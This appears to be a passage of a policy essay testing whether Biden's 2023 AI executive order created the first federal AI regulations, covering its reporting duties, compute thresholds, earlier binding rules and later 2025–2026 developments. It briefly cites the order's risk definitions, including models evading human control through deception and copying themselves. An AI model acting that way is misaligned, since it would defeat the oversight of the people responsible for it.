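Federal agencies had put binding duties on AI companies for years before Biden signed the 2023 order, so the claim that it contained the first federal regulations on AI is also wrong. It is a better claim than the other two, though. Trump's orders and the statutes on research and government use imposed nothing on companies, and one provision of Biden's order did. The claim needs three premises:

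1. An executive order can be a regulation.
2. This one bound companies.
3. Nothing federal had bound AI companies before.

### Whether an executive order can be a regulation

The first premise fails on the strict definition of regulation, because regulations come from agencies. But presidents sometimes bind private people directly. When a president imposes sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, banks have to freeze the target's property even if no agency has written a rule about it. This is regulation in the everyday sense. Harris and Jaikaran, who are careful with such terms, describe the 2023 order as working partly through "regulation of industry".

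Biden's order did not work like a sanctions order, however. Its toughest provision directs that "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" companies to report, so a company that read it on the day of the signing had nothing to do yet. Several other provisions would also have reached people outside government, but only after an agency acted:

- Sections 4.2(c) and (d) told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud-computing companies. They would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.
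- Section 4.3(a)(iv) told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure.
- Section 4.4(b)(iii) told agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. This is a condition on a grant, so a laboratory could escape it by turning down the money.

The 2023 order's cloud provisions extend Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. That order had already proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

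### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2(a) was the provision that did lead to duties for AI companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The law firm Covington pointed out in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that Biden had not identified which power under the Act he was relying on. The Commerce Department identified it in a Federal Register notice (2024) as the president's power to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The words "or otherwise" meant that the department could demand reports without first making a regulation.

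The duty applied to two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is trained on broad data, can be used in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still meets the definition.

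These companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that anyone needs to run a copy of it), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Until NIST wrote its testing guidelines, the third item covered the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to affect events online or in the physical world, and whether a model could copy or spread itself. A company that had not run such tests had no results to hand over. The section also did not set a safety standard that a model had to meet.

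The second group was any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Biden told the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters were large enough to report. In the meantime, he set thresholds in operations, meaning single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication:

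| What | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, on a network of over 100 gigabits per second |

A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was at half the reporting threshold, so its developer did not have to report it. The same amount of computing used on a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences would have been 500 times the threshold for such models.

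The cluster threshold could apply to a developer whose models were all too small to report. A cluster that can do 10^20 operations per second would need about 12 days at its theoretical maximum to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs get well under the maximum, and at 40% of it, the same computation would take about 29 days. The 5 × 10^25 model would take about two weeks at that rate. Its developer would not have to report the model, but whoever possessed the cluster would have to report the cluster.

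The general threshold was high for its time. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers' estimates that put it above any model trained by then, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department still thought the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The duty therefore applied mostly to the next generation of models, which is why the clause on planned training matters so much.

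### How far the government enforced it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report information, "especially AI safety test results".

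The second premise is therefore true. The survey was compulsory, and under the Act anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But it affected few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds. It must keep their answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the government learned from them.

Biden had asked for reports "on an ongoing basis", which a one-time survey could not provide, so on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation requiring them. Every quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that they planned for the following six months. The bureau would then send them questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this for seven quarters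 in a row. The bureau expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. It also proposed to raise the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and to drop the condition that the machines sit in one data centre. It would cover biological models in a separate survey.

Because the Act is about national defence, the bureau had to explain how AI safety tests were relevant. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software increasingly build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which models are reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them. This is a plausible reading of a broad statute, though the order's wording suggests that Biden was at least as worried about the models themselves as about supplying the armed forces with good ones.

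The proposed regulation apparently never took effect, so the reporting duty did not become a regulation in the strict sense. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, three months before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from that November, still lists it as a proposal. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a final version or a notice of withdrawal.

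### Binding rules before 2023

The claim fails on its third premise. Before the 2023 order, at least four federal measures already bound companies that make AI, products containing it, or the chips it runs on.

| Measure | Who had to obey | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of retinal diagnostic software, April 2018 | Makers of the software | A medical product that contains AI |
| Export control on software for analysing satellite imagery, January 2020 | Exporters of the software | AI itself |
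| Crash-reporting order for automated driving, June 2021 | Named carmakers and operators | Vehicles that contain AI |
| Chip export rules, October 2022 | Exporters of chips and chipmaking tools | The hardware for AI |

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA created a new category of device for it, now section 886.1100 of its regulations, covering software that uses an "adaptive algorithm" to screen images of the eye. Makers have to document how the algorithm works, provide clinical evidence of its accuracy, train users, and plan how they will handle changes that could affect safety. They have to satisfy the FDA before they can sell the device, which is far stricter than section 4.2 of the 2023 order, under which developers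 had to report on their models but could release them at any time. The FDA had also approved software for spotting possible tumours in mammograms as early as 1998, so binding federal rules on AI could be dated earlier than 2018.

The 2020 export control is the best counterexample because it is clearly about AI. On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to export certain software to any country except Canada. The rule covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a standard type of AI for recognising images, to find objects in satellite and aerial imagery. It applies only if the software also has several other features, including a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of the object. The rule is therefore very narrow, and it places no limits on selling the software inside the United States, but it is a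 regulation in the strict sense and it binds companies.

The order that most resembles section 4.2 came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. On 29 June 2021 it required more than 100 named manufacturers and operators to report crashes that happened while an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use, or within 30 seconds of its use. They had one day to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. Waymo and Tesla, which both had to comply, are AI companies by any reasonable standard. In both this order and the 2024 survey, an agency used an existing statute to compel companies to provide information, without a rulemaking. The main difference is that the AI developers had to report what they were planning rather than harm that had already happened.

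The chip rules of 7 October 2022 had the largest commercial effect. They required a licence to export advanced chips to China, with performance limits that covered Nvidia's A100, then a leading chip for training large models. They also restricted tools for making such chips. Because the rules regulate hardware, they are weaker evidence that the government had regulated AI. But the government was already using the supply of computing power to influence who could build large models, a year before Biden used computing power to decide who had to report.

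General consumer protection and civil rights laws also applied to AI companies before the 2023 order. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Biden acknowledged these existing obligations in section 2(e) of the order, which states that using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations".

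A defender of the claim could reply, with some justification, that in October 2023 "AI" meant systems like ChatGPT, not software for reading eye scans. None of the four measures applied to a company merely because it trained a large general-purpose model in the United States. A developer that sold no medical devices or cars and exported nothing sensitive could train a model of any size without telling the government. After the survey of January 2024, the largest developers had to tell it. The 2023 order therefore seems to have created the first federal requirement that developers of the largest general-purpose models report on them, whatever the models are for.

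Only the choice of industry was new, though. The bureau regularly uses the same part of the Defense Production Act to survey other industries about their finances, supply chains and research.

### The revocation and the position in late 2026

Trump revoked the 2023 order 360 days after the survey went out. Stanford HAI stopped updating its tracker of agencies' progress on the order's tasks. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the Commerce Department still has the power to collect them under a separate 2012 order. A later administration could reissue the survey without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force.

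Biden's officials issued one more binding rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before they left office. It mainly sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, but Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it also put "first-of-its-kind restrictions" on exporting model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It later considered its own rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* reported in March 2026 that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the draft.

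The closest successor to section 4.2 is the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) reports that officials would have up to 30 days to assess a model before its release. In this respect the order goes further than Biden's, which gave the government reports about models but no time to examine the models before release. But developers can refuse, and the Washington Times (2026) reported that the order explicitly rules out any reading of it as a licensing or clearance requirement. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House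 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the White House's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. AI companies signed an accord the same day, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes as a voluntary safety pact. Robles reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

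One report from 2026 would change this picture if it is true. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) writes that the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills calls this the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights. The report appeared on a small news site and is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if the report is accurate, the claim that this was a first is doubtful, because the Diffusion Rule had put controls on weights seventeen months earlier. At most, the licence requirement would be the first such control that the government tried to enforce.

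Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models by early December 2026. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers that September, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treats a federal standard as something the new Congress might produce. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, writes that one of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, could become "the nation's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight". It might well be the first federal one, but California passed a law on frontier developers in September 2025, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois now have them too, with requirements on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.
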